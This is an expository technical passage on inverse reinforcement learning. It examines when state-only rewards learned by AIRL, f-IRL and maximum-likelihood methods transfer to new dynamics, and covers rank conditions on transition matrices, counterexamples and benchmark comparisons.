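The random decision processes have 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The agent starts in state 1 and earns a reward of 1 whenever it acts in state 0. Fu and colleagues stored the rewards in tables and computed policies by soft value iteration, so planning errors could hardly affect the results. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while state-action AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. When the transition probabilities were redrawn, the state-only reward still led to an optimal policy, but the state-action reward led to one barely better than random.

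Theorem C.1 doesn't explain this success, because it assumes deterministic dynamics and randomly drawn transitions are normally stochastic. In 2021, Cao and colleagues published a different condition that such transitions usually meet. Under that condition, the demonstrator's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

In the maze, a point mass has to reach a goal behind a wall. It can only go round the wall on the left during training and on the right during the test, so an agent that repeats the demonstrated route gets stuck. The ant learns to run forwards, and when healthy it does this with its body turned sideways. With its two front legs disabled and shrunk, it has to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs.

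The table below gives mean scores over five runs, measured by the true reward. GAN-GCL is Finn and colleagues' 2016 method for whole trajectories, and GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning. The maze scores for AIRL and the true reward come from the copy of the results on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores (*Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*). The ant score for state-action AIRL comes from the same site (*Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*).

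| Method | Inputs of the learned reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, optimised in the test environment | not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

State-action AIRL did slightly worse in the maze than the copied GAIL policy, as one would expect if its reward is close to the pure imitation reward, log π(a|s). State-only AIRL scored nearly as high as the true reward in the maze but only 41% as high on the ant.

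The two GAN-GCL rows show that restricting the reward to states isn't enough for transfer. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the learned reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in the training environment, and GAN-GCL did not learn such a reward. Even without a change of environment, it failed on every standard imitation task except balancing a pendulum. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator overfitting when it classifies whole trajectories.

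A low transfer score can also mean that the reward is hard to optimise from scratch. In adversarial training, the discriminator only has to correct the current policy, so the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. Fu and colleagues partly countered this by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. The ant's 59% shortfall could therefore come from an incorrect reward, poor optimisation, or both.

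Restricting the reward to states lowered scores in ordinary imitation, where the environment does not change. With 50 demonstrations, state-only AIRL scored 891.9 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, against 1839.8 for state-action AIRL and 1811.2 for the demonstrator. The gap between the two versions of AIRL was much smaller on the healthy ant (1089.3 against 1238.6) and on a swimming robot (136.4 against 139.1).

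### A rerun, and a state-action reward that transferred better

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the maze and ant tests with five random seeds. State-only AIRL again beat state-action AIRL, scoring −8.07 against −19.28 in the maze and 175.51 against 46.12 on the ant. The true reward gave scores of −4.98 in the maze and 432.66 on the ant. The scores differ from those of 2017, but state-only AIRL again reached 41% of the true reward's score on the ant.

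In the rerun, state-only AIRL again imitated worse than state-action AIRL, and by a wider margin. On HalfCheetah, it scored 121.10, compared with 1826.26 for state-action AIRL. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to the true rewards of such tasks, which reward speed but also penalise large motor torques, a penalty that a state-only reward cannot express. They report that the ant moved aggressively under the state-only reward and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. If they are right, the 2017 theorems do not cover the ant test, because the theorems assume a true reward that depends only on the state.

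Their own method learns a state-action reward and scored higher than state-only AIRL in both transfer tests, with −7.01 in the maze and 348.43 on the ant. It keeps AIRL's discriminator but ties the potential to empowerment, a measure of how strongly the agent's actions influence the next state. It also trains the policy with an empowerment-based term meant to prevent overfitting to the demonstrations.

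Nothing in the theory guarantees this result. Write Φ for the empowerment potential and V for the true soft value. If training under deterministic dynamics reached AIRL's optimum, the learned reward would be

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ( V − Φ )(T(s,a)) − ( V − Φ )(s),

which is the true reward plus absorbed shaping with potential V − Φ. This potential is constant only if empowerment happens to equal the true value up to a constant, and the value depends on the task whereas empowerment does not. The reward may still transfer well if V − Φ is small, or if the change of dynamics hardly affects it.

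A reward with absorbed shaping can pass this kind of test. In the earlier example with destinations x and y, it still led to the right action after the exchange whenever the two potentials differed by less than 5. A state-only reward that contains an error can also pass. On the chessboard grid, the earlier error of +9 on white cells and −10 on black cells would go undetected however an experimenter rearranged the walls, because every move would still change the colour of the cell. A reward that succeeds in one changed maze is at best disentangled with respect to two dynamics, the old and the new, whereas the claim in Theorem 5.1 covers all dynamics.

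### f-IRL: matching the states that the demonstrator visits

AIRL infers the reward from single steps, so it needs the function h to account for future value. Tianwei Ni and colleagues avoid the need for h in *f-IRL* by adjusting a state-only reward until an agent that optimises it visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. The agent's planning accounts for future value, and there is no shaping function to discard afterwards. The method needs only the demonstrator's states, not its actions, and can also work from a hand-written description of how often the agent should visit each state.

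Let d_E(s) be the share of time steps that the demonstrator spends in state s, and d_θ(s) the share for a soft-optimal agent with reward r_θ(s), where θ stands for the reward's parameters. f-IRL minimises

L(θ) = Σ d_θ(s) f( d_E(s)/d_θ(s) ), with the sum over states s.

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, unrelated to the f in AIRL's discriminator. L is called an f-divergence. If f is strictly convex at 1, L is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The function f(u) = u log u gives the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises the agent for neglecting states that the demonstrator visits. The function f(u) = −log u gives the reverse divergence, which heavily penalises the agent for visiting states that the demonstrator avoids.

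For episodes of N steps and a weight α on entropy, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/αN) Cov( Σₜ w(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ), where w(s) = f(u) − u f'(u) and u = d_E(s)/d_θ(s).

The covariance is over the agent's trajectories. The weight w(s) is the derivative of one term of L with respect to d_θ(s), so it measures how L responds when the agent spends more time in s. Ni and colleagues take the probability of a trajectory to be proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(total reward/α). Raising a state's reward therefore increases the probability of trajectories that visit it more often than average and decreases the probability of the others. Multiplying the two effects and averaging over trajectories gives the covariance.

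In a small example with α = 1, an agent chooses once between states x and y. The demonstrator picks x 90% of the time, and the agent currently picks it 50%. With the forward divergence, w(s) = −u, which is −1.8 for x and −0.2 for y. The gradient is then −0.4 for the reward of x and +0.4 for the reward of y, so gradient descent raises the reward of x and lowers that of y. It stops when the reward of x is higher by log 9 ≈ 2.2, where the agent also picks x 90% of the time.

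The formula for trajectory probabilities describes a soft-optimal agent exactly only if the dynamics are deterministic. Under stochastic dynamics, the factor exp(total reward/α) also makes lucky transitions more likely, even though the agent can't control them. Ni and colleagues derive the gradient without restricting it to deterministic dynamics. In practice, this gradient gives too little guidance while the agent behaves very differently from the demonstrator, so they compute the covariance over an equal mix of agent and demonstrator trajectories. This change biases the gradient until the two distributions match.

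The disentanglement theorem for f-IRL is Theorem 5.1 applied to that method, with the same decomposability condition. It relies on the proof of Theorem 5.1, so it has the same gap for stochastic dynamics.

The theorem also assumes that the two policies match, but the method matches state visits. For state-only rewards, matching visits imply matching policies if both policies are soft-optimal with the same weight on entropy. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for r and the agent for r', and they visit states equally often. The total of a state-only reward depends only on those visits, so both policies get the same total reward under r'. Since the agent's policy is optimal for r', it must have at least as much entropy as the demonstrator's. Likewise, the demonstrator's policy is optimal for r, so it must have at least as much entropy as the agent's. The entropies are therefore equal,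 and the demonstrator's policy is also optimal for r'. A soft-optimal policy is unique in the states it can reach, so the two policies are the same.

This argument fails if the demonstrator's reward depends on actions. Imagine three states in a ring and a demonstrator that always moves clockwise because its reward is for clockwise moves. From a random starting point, it spends a third of its time in each state. An agent with a constant reward moves in either direction at random and produces the same distribution, so f-IRL has no mismatch to correct.

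### f-IRL's experiments

Ni and colleagues reused the code for the disabled ant. f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older maximum-likelihood method that they also restricted to state-only rewards, scored 145.5. Their own run of AIRL could not match its 2017 score of 130.3, so they list the 2017 score instead. The small lead over AIRL therefore compares scores from different implementations. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL's best seed reached 232.5. They list −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze. The score for the ant was −58.8.

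A more basic requirement is that the reward work in the environment where it was learned. Ni and colleagues checked this by training new policies from scratch on rewards learned from one demonstration. With f-IRL's rewards, the new policies reached 93% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on the healthy ant. With AIRL's reward, the new policy reached −3% on HalfCheetah. Ni and colleagues didn't test AIRL's rewards on the other three robots because AIRL had imitated so poorly there. Their version of AIRL used a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, in place of the original one, and it worked badly even after extensive tuning.

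In another experiment, Ni and colleagues used the learned reward as a potential. The agent is a point that starts in one corner of a square room and earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner, but only 0.1 for reaching either of the other two. Soft actor-critic always ended up with 0.1. Ni and colleagues learned a reward r_prior(s) for visiting the whole room evenly, with higher values further from the start, and added γr_prior(s') − r_prior(s) to the task reward. This helped the agent find the distant goal. By the 1999 theorem, adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the learned reward is incorrect, provided that the potential is zero when the 30-step episode ends. Otherwise the agent also earns a bonus for finishing far from the start, where the goal is.

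### Maximum-likelihood rewards

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. They maximise the discounted log-probability of those actions under the soft-optimal policy for r_θ. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the value terms of successive steps cancel on average, and the objective becomes

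E_demonstrator[ Σₜ γ^t r_θ(sₜ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ].

The first term is the reward the demonstrator collects under r_θ, and the second is the soft value an optimal agent would obtain from the starting state. For a state-only reward, the first term depends only on the demonstrator's states, so the method can work without recorded actions.

The cancellation also holds under stochastic dynamics, because the objective averages over next states. Maximum likelihood therefore avoids AIRL's difficulty in fitting every transition, but it does not resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 5.1. If two state-only rewards produce the same policy in training, the demonstrations are equally probable under both, so the method cannot identify the correct one.

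Zeng and colleagues' algorithm alternates between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on the reward. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the objective is concave, so a point with zero gradient is a global optimum. This guarantee covers how well the reward fits the demonstrations, but not whether it transfers.

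Their imitation results cast doubt on Qureshi and colleagues' explanation for AIRL's losses on HalfCheetah, which was that torque penalties make state-only rewards unsuitable there. If that were the reason, the maximum-likelihood method and f-IRL should also have done poorly with state-only rewards. But with one demonstration, the maximum-likelihood method scored 4472.85 on HalfCheetah with a state-only reward and 4086.92 with a state-action reward, and f-IRL also came close to the demonstrator. On the healthy ant, the maximum-likelihood method scored higher with the state-action reward, 4984.34 to 4675.34. AIRL's large loss on HalfCheetah probably has more to do with how it learns the reward.

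Zeng and colleagues also used the disabled ant to test transfer. The table shows each learned reward's score in the four studies as a percentage of the true reward's score.

| Study | Method | Inputs of the reward | Learned reward | True reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL | state | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | state | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
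| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | state and action | 46.1 | 432.7 | 11% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL with empowerment | state and action | 348.4 | 432.7 | 81% |
| *f-IRL* | f-IRL | state | 141.1 | 315.5 | 45% |
| *f-IRL* | maximum entropy | state | 145.5 | 315.5 | 46% |
| Zeng and colleagues | f-IRL | state | 156.5 | 320.2 | 49% |
| Zeng and colleagues | maximum likelihood | state | 187.7 | 320.2 | 59% |

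The percentages are only a rough guide, since the studies used different learning algorithms and numbers of demonstrations. All four also disabled the same two legs of the same robot, so they provide little evidence about other changes. Only Fu and colleagues and Qureshi and colleagues isolated the effect of the restriction, by running the same method with and without actions as an input. Zeng and colleagues included one method with a state-action reward, IQ-Learn, which scored −1.04. But IQ-Learn derives its reward from an estimated Q-function, so its failure could have other causes.

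Zeng and colleagues also trained directly on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the healthy one. The maximum-likelihood method scored 221.51 and f-IRL 188.85, both higher than when they reused a reward learned on the healthy ant. AIRL scored −5.39. Training this way fits the reward under the new dynamics, so that the disabled ant's states resemble the healthy ant's as closely as its body allows. The higher scores therefore don't show that a reward learned under one set of dynamics remains valid under another.

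## 2021: the condition needed when transitions are stochastic

Theorem 5.1 fails under stochastic transitions because two actions can lead to the same average potential without leading to states of equal potential. In 2021 Cao and colleagues replaced the faulty step with an exact condition on the dynamics. A soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the agent's choice of action changes the function's average next value.

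### All rewards that give one policy

The result starts from the formula given earlier for the rewards that explain a policy π under fixed dynamics T,

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s') | s,a ],

where v can be any function of the state. The formula is easy to check. If v is the value function, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a] = log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) equals v(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. In the other direction, any reward that makes π soft-optimal has some value function V with Q = log π + V, and subtracting γE[V(s')] from Q gives the formula again. So the formula covers every reward that explains π.

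Cao and colleagues illustrated the freedom in v with a randomly generated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They fitted a state-action reward from six random starting points, using the exact policy and transition probabilities, so more demonstrations could not have helped. The fitted reward reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but did not match the true reward.

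The economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved a closely related result 19 years earlier in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). They studied people who repeatedly choose among several alternatives and whose payoffs include random shocks that the analyst can't see. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference alternative, exactly one set of current payoffs for the other alternatives matches the observed choices. If the analyst fixes these quantities differently, a different set of payoffs matches the same choices equally well.

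The two results overlap but differ in scope. Magnac and Thesmar allowed almost any continuous distribution of shocks, but they proved their result for two periods and noted that the proof extends to any finite number. Cao and colleagues' formula covers an infinite horizon, but only for the soft-optimal choice rule. Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's 1993 proof that every dynamic model of this kind is indistinguishable from a static one, in which people ignore the future. For soft-optimal agents, the static model corresponds to the pure imitation reward log π(a|s).

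### When the policy determines a state-only reward

Restricting the reward to states removes much of this freedom, because most choices of v make the reward vary with the action. If two state-only rewards r and r' have the same soft-optimal policy under T, then, as in the proof of Theorem 5.1,

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[ f(s') | s,a ] − f(s), for every action a,

where f is the value function of r minus that of r', and E[f(s')|s,a] is the same for every action in s. Conversely, any f with this property gives a second state-only reward with the same policy.

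The agent cannot influence the average next value of such an f. Constant functions always qualify, and they change the reward only by a constant. The reward is ambiguous if a non-constant function qualifies too.

We can use linear algebra to check whether such a function exists. The action-difference matrix has a row T(·|s,a) − T(·|s,b) for each state s and each action a other than a chosen reference action b. Differences between other pairs of actions are combinations of these rows, so adding them wouldn't change the rank. Multiplying a row by f gives E[f(s')|s,a] − E[f(s')|s,b], so the functions that the agent cannot influence are exactly those that the matrix maps to zero.

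Each row sums to zero, because it is the difference of two probability distributions. The matrix therefore sends every constant function to zero, and with n states its rank is at most n − 1. If the rank is n − 1, only constants qualify and r' − r is constant. If the rank is lower, some non-constant f qualifies, and the two rewards really do differ. At the state where f is largest, f(s) − γE[f(s')] is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of f, and where f is smallest it is at most (1 − γ) times the minimum. So r' − r cannot be constant. This proves the theorem:

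A soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the action-difference matrix has rank n − 1.

Cao and colleagues state the rank condition in another form, requiring that any vector that the differences for all actions map to zero be constant. Their statement also allows γ = 0, where the theorem fails. In that case the agent ignores the future and receives r(s) whatever it does, so it chooses at random and its policy carries no information about r. The proof above requires γ to be strictly between 0 and 1.

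Kang asks what AIRL would need under stochastic transitions and arrives at the same requirement, which he calls a completeness condition. He warns that transition probabilities can depend on the action without meeting this condition, because two different distributions can give a non-constant function the same average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results on reward identifiability from finite problems to general state and action spaces.

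### Whether any state-only reward fits

The theorem assumes that some state-only reward explains the policy. Cao and colleagues also show how to test this assumption. A state-only reward exists if and only if some function v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ Σ [ T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b) ] v(s')

for every state s and action a, with the sum over next states s'. With k actions, this makes n(k − 1) equations for n unknowns, so most policies have no solution when there are more than two actions.

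The equations can also be used to compute the reward. One estimates π and T by counting how often each action and each transition occurs, solves for v, and puts v into the formula for r. Every action then gives the same r(s). If there is no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the v with the smallest squared error, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

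The test can be demanding in a one-dimensional control problem, where the state and action are numbers and the next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise. Cao and colleagues find that a quadratic state-only reward can explain the demonstrator's behaviour only if its average action depends on the state in a specific way. When the noise has a fixed size, the average action must exactly cancel the influence of the current state, so that the agent aims for the same next state wherever it is. This is expected because the reward does not penalise actions, so the agent has no reason to approach its target gradually. If a demonstrator does approach gradually, no quadratic state-only reward can explain its behaviour.

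Passing the test doesn't prove that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, because an action-dependent reward can produce the same policy as a state-only one, as in the next example.

### A counterexample to Theorem 5.1

Suppose an environment has three states, L, M and R. In every state, action a leads to L or R with probability ½ each, and action b leads to M. All three states share a predecessor, so they are linked and the decomposability condition holds. According to Theorem 5.1, any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator should therefore transfer to all dynamics.

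The rank condition fails, however. The action-difference matrix has one row for each state, and every row is (½, −1, ½). Its rank is 1, but three states require rank 2. The non-constant function f = (−1, 0, 1), with values listed in the order L, M, R, has an average next value of zero after either action. Substituting f into the equation for r' − r gives (1, 0, −1). The rewards r = (0, 0, 1) and r' = (1, 0, 0) therefore have the same policy, although r rewards the agent for being in R and r' rewards it for being in L.

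The agent can choose between M and a gamble on L or R, but it cannot favour L over R. With γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.45 more than M under either reward, so a soft-optimal agent picks a with probability 0.611. Every reward of the form (c, 0, 1 − c) gives this policy, including (100, 0, −99).

If the dynamics change so that a leads to L and b leads to R in every state, the two rewards make opposite actions optimal.

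| Reward | Probability of a in training | Probability of a after the change |
|---|---|---|
| True reward r = (0, 0, 1) | 0.611 | 0.289 |
| r' = (1, 0, 0) | 0.611 | 0.711 |
| (½, 0, ½) | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| 0.45 for taking action a, 0 for b | 0.611 | 0.611 |

An agent that optimises r' goes to R 29% of the time, compared with 71% under the true reward. A strictly optimal agent with reward r' would never go to R again.

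The last row of the table is the action-dependent reward mentioned above. A common econometric assumption would produce the same reward here. As Kang describes it, the assumption is that the analyst knows one action in each state whose reward is zero. The policy then determines the whole state-action reward, even when transitions are stochastic. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent.

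That description is accurate as long as the dynamics don't change. If the reference action's true reward is not zero, the assumption adds absorbed shaping to the reward. The potential Φ(s) is the true reward an agent would accumulate by starting in s and always taking the reference action. In the example, suppose the analyst assumes that b earns nothing in any state. Under the true reward, always taking b earns 1 from R and 0 from the other two states, so Φ = (0, 0, 1). The shaped reward is then 0.45 for a and zero for b in every state. This reward depends only on the action, so it produces the same policy wherever the actions lead. The learned reward transfers only if the reference action truly earns the demonstrator zero, or at least the same amount, in every state.

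### When linked states are enough

Adding a third action c that always leads to L fixes the example. The difference between c and b is (1, −1, 0), which raises the rank to 2. The demonstrator's choices between L and M now show how much it values L, and its choices between the gamble and M then show how much it values R.

Cao and colleagues give a general version of this repair. Suppose that in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. If a state has m possible successors, f must have the same average after every action, which gives m independent equations for its m values at those successors. Equal values solve the equations, and independence rules out any other solution. So f has the same value at all successors of a state, as in the deterministic case, and the chains of links make it constant everywhere.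 Under this assumption, or under deterministic dynamics, the policy determines a state-only reward if and only if all states are linked.

Without either assumption, links are still necessary but not sufficient, because they can come from noise that the agent doesn't control. Suppose that in the earlier chessboard-coloured grid, where every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, 10% of moves fail and leave the agent where it is. Each cell can now lead both to itself and to its neighbours, so all cells are linked. But moves fail equally often in every direction, so the failures cancel when one action's probabilities are subtracted from another's. The action-difference matrix is 0.9 times the matrix for the grid without failures, and its rank is still n − 2. The agent cannot influence the colour of its next cell, so its policy doesn't reveal how the reward is divided between the colours.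 Adding an action for staying put would solve the problem, because the agent could then choose whether to change colour.

The same calculation shows that this kind of noise does not reduce the rank either. In Klassen's grid world, where moves succeed with probability 0.8, the action-difference matrix is 0.8 times that of the deterministic grid, so a state-only reward is recoverable in both grids or in neither.

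### Why AIRL's random environments could work

The rank condition helps explain the experiment that Theorem C.1 could not. Fu and colleagues used random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, so the matrix has 16 × 3 = 48 rows and needs rank 15. Each state contributes at most three independent rows, but the rank is computed over the rows from all states together, so five states can be enough. If the transition probabilities come from a continuous distribution, the rank is 15 with probability 1.

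These environments don't meet the condition of one independent action per successor, because an action may lead to any of the 16 states and there are only four actions. This shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With rank 15, any method that matches the demonstrator's policy exactly with a state-only reward must find the true reward up to a constant, which is what Fu and colleagues observed. The 48 equations for v have only 15 independent unknowns once the constant is set aside, so the other 33 equations can be used to check whether the reward is state-only. This count doesn't explain how AIRL matched the policy, because AIRL's discriminator generally cannot fit the advantage on every stochastic transition.

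Random transitions are an advantage here. If each action in each state instead led to one fixed next state, drawn uniformly from the 16, about 23% of such environments would have at least one state with no predecessor, and the demonstrations would leave that state's reward undetermined.

A matrix can also have the required rank but only barely. In the three-state example, suppose that from M, action a leads to L with probability 0.51 and to R with probability 0.49, and that everything else stays the same. The rank rises to 2, so the exact policy now distinguishes r from r'. But the differences are tiny:

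| Reward | Probability of a in M | Probability of a in L and R |
|---|---|---|
| r = (0, 0, 1) | 0.6097 | 0.6118 |
| r' = (1, 0, 0) | 0.6116 | 0.6095 |

Telling these policies apart reliably would take hundreds of thousands of recorded choices. Cao and colleagues note that errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities are inevitable, so in practice the linear equations must also be well conditioned. They measure this by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second-smallest. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. The smallest is always zero because constants always solve the equations, so they use the second-smallest. Small errors in the policy cause only small errors in the reward when the ratio is close to 1, but if it is very large, the reward is recoverable only in theory.

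### Testing one known change of dynamics

The rank condition guarantees transfer to all dynamics. Someone who knows in advance that T will change to a particular T' needs less. The learned reward r' and the true reward r have the same soft-optimal policy under T' if and only if their difference is also a shaping term there. That is, there must be a function f' with

r'(s) − r(s) = γE'[ f'(s') | s,a ] − f'(s), for every action a,

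where E' averages over next states under T'. The function f' need not be the same as the f for the original dynamics.

There is no need to search for f'. Write e(s) for the error r'(s) − r(s), and W(s) for −f'(s). The equation becomes

W(s) = e(s) + γE'[ W(s') | s,a ], for every action a.

W(s) is the total discounted error the agent collects from s onwards, and it must be the same whatever the agent does. The test is to compute W for an agent that always takes one fixed action, then check that taking any other action first would give the same total.

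The true reward is unknown, and so is the error, but the demonstrations limit what the error can be. Each function f that the agent cannot influence under T gives one possible error, γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s). Because the equations are linear, only a set of functions that can be scaled and added to produce all the others needs testing. If every function in this set passes, every state-only reward that explains the demonstrations is disentangled with respect to T and T'.

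In the three-state example, the only possible error, apart from scaling and constants, is (1, 0, −1). It fails the test when a leads to L and b leads to R, because the agent can then choose which error to collect. It passes if a instead leads to L and R with probability ¼ each and to M with probability ½. The agent still cannot favour L over R, so r and r' still agree.

As explained earlier, the chessboard grid's error of +9 on white cells and −10 on black ones passes when the walls move and fails when the agent can choose to stay put. It also passes if each attempted move starts to have a 10% chance of failing, whatever its direction. With γ = 0.9, the total error changes from 0 to 0.52 for an agent starting on a white cell and from −10 to −10.52 for one starting on a black cell. These totals still don't depend on the agent's actions, but they correspond to a different f'.

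As with mild absorbed shaping, the best action may still be correct under a reward that fails the test. The reward (0.4, 0, 0.6) also explains the demonstrations in the three-state example. When the dynamics change so that action a leads to L and action b leads to R, a strictly optimal agent with this reward correctly chooses b. A soft-optimal agent chooses b only 54% of the time, compared with 71% under the true reward.

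## State-only rewards that still carry the demonstrator's dynamics

A learned state-only reward can fail in a new environment even if transitions are deterministic. This happens when some states share no predecessor, when the demonstrator shows only its best action, or when the true reward depends on the action. In each case, the learned reward takes only the current state as input, but its values reflect where actions led during the demonstrations.

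### States that share no predecessor

A state-only reward can contain absorbed shaping if the current state alone determines the potential of the next one. For example, the earlier error on the chessboard-coloured grid (+9 on white cells and −10 on black ones) is absorbed shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 for white cells and 10 for black ones.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step from a white goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is then 10 at the goal, 9 on other white cells and −10 on black cells. Both rewards produce the same behaviour while the agent has to keep moving, but not once a "stay" action is added. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the goal forever is worth 100 under the learned reward, and staying on any other white cell is worth 90. For an agent on a white cell two moves from the goal, the rewards on the way are 9 and a discounted −9, which cancel,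 so going to the goal is worth 0.81·100 = 81. This is less than 90, so the agent stays where it is. If the goal is black, waiting there earns −9 per step, and the agent stays on a white cell permanently.

Other numbers would work as well as 9 and −10. Every route alternates between the colours, so adding any constant to all white cells and any other constant to all black cells leaves behaviour unchanged. We can therefore use the demonstrations to compare cells of the same colour, but not to compare white cells with black ones. Choosing the smallest reward that fits doesn't solve this. A demonstrator that earns 1 on every white cell and 0 on every black one moves at random, so the smallest reward that fits its behaviour is zero everywhere. An agent with that reward would have no reason to wait on a white cell if the dynamics changed to allow waiting.

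*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) examines which deterministic environments let an observer recover the reward up to a constant. The demonstrator is soft-optimal over a fixed number of steps, and its reward may depend on the state and action but not on time. With deterministic dynamics and one starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer can learn how the totals of all possible trajectories differ. These differences give a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the rewards of single steps.

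Their answer depends on the lengths of cycles, which are routes that return to their starting point. If every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, then long enough episodes determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Every cycle on the chessboard grid has an even length, so the environment is periodic and the equations cannot separate the colours. Letting the agent stay in just one cell creates a cycle of length 1, which makes the environment aperiodic. Kim and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

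The deadline explains why this result seems to contradict the formula of Cao and colleagues, by which demonstrations in one environment never determine an unrestricted state-action reward. As in the episodic tasks that Grześ studied, no later step cancels the potential of the final state. If the agent can choose among final states with different potentials, shaping changes its behaviour near the end, where an observer can detect it. On the chessboard grid, the starting colour and the number of steps fix the final colour, so an observer learns nothing about the two colours from a deadline.

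Aperiodicity is a weaker condition than decomposability, which requires chains of shared predecessors to link all states. An environment that Cao and colleagues use to illustrate the deadline result meets the first condition but not the second. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The environment has cycles of length 2 and 3, so it is aperiodic, but only B and C share a predecessor, so no chain links A to them.

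Without a deadline, adding −10 to the reward of A and 9 to that of B is undetectable at γ = 0.9, because the discounted extra reward starting from A adds up to −10 whatever route the agent takes. If the dynamics later changed so that the agent could stay in B, it would collect the extra 9 at every step. With a deadline, the error shows up when an agent in A has two steps left. The extra 9 for its next step in B is discounted to 0.9·9 = 8.1, so the agent prefers B to C by 8.1 more than it should. By Cao and colleagues' bound, a horizon of seven steps is enough to determine the whole reward in this environment.

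The deadline helps only if the demonstrator plans for it. The observer also needs a separate estimate of the policy for each number of remaining steps, which takes many episodes rather than one long recording. A recording that stops at an arbitrary moment doesn't contain this information.

### Adding a way to stay put

Based on their theorem, Kim and colleagues recommend that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path past cheese, traps and the scent of females build a maze in which the mouse can remain still. Without a deadline, one resting place may not be enough. In a ring that the mouse can only run round clockwise, a single resting cell is linked to the next cell because they share a predecessor, but all other cells remain unlinked. A safer design, which Fu and colleagues mention, has a stay action in every state and lets the mouse get from any state to any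 other. The stay action has to be available while the demonstrator is acting. Adding it afterwards, as on the chessboard grid, exposes the error.

A machine with momentum has states it can't stay in. One example is a cart whose state is its position x and speed v. At each step the position becomes x + v, and the action changes only the speed. All successors of a state therefore have the same position, so states with different positions are never linked. A state-only reward can then include γΦ(x + v) − Φ(x) for any potential Φ(x). With Φ(x) = x and γ = 0.9, this equals 0.9v − 0.1x, which rewards speed but has no effect on behaviour in training.

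No action can keep a moving cart at the same position and the same speed, so the cart cannot have a stay action in every state. Kim and colleagues need only one state of rest, which they reasonably expect physical environments to have. The cart's error is also harmless under many changes. A heavier load or a weaker motor alters how the speed responds to the action, but the next position is still x + v, so the bonus remains correct shaping. The error becomes harmful on a slippery track, where the wheels turn at speed v but the cart advances by only v/2. The agent then receives an undeserved reward of 0.45 per step for each unit of wheel speed. In simulated robots, the next position depends on speed in a similar way, although the relation need not be exact when a simulator runs several physics steps per action.

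### States that the data leave out

Demonstrations can miss some of the necessary links even when the environment has them all. As with the start state earlier, AIRL can assign an arbitrary reward to a state that no recorded transition enters. Kang adds that the learned reward g is unconstrained in any state that no recorded transition leaves, and that deterministic systems with little branching routinely lack either the necessary links or demonstrations that cover them.

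Recordings that stop on arrival contain no transition out of the final state. If a delivery robot's recordings end at the customer's door, g(door) can take any value, and a neural network will fill it in from similar-looking states. This doesn't matter while every episode ends at the door, but in a building where the robot has to pass through that doorway on its way elsewhere, the arbitrary value can attract the robot or keep it away. Recording a few more steps after arrival fixes this if the demonstrator is still acting on its reward.

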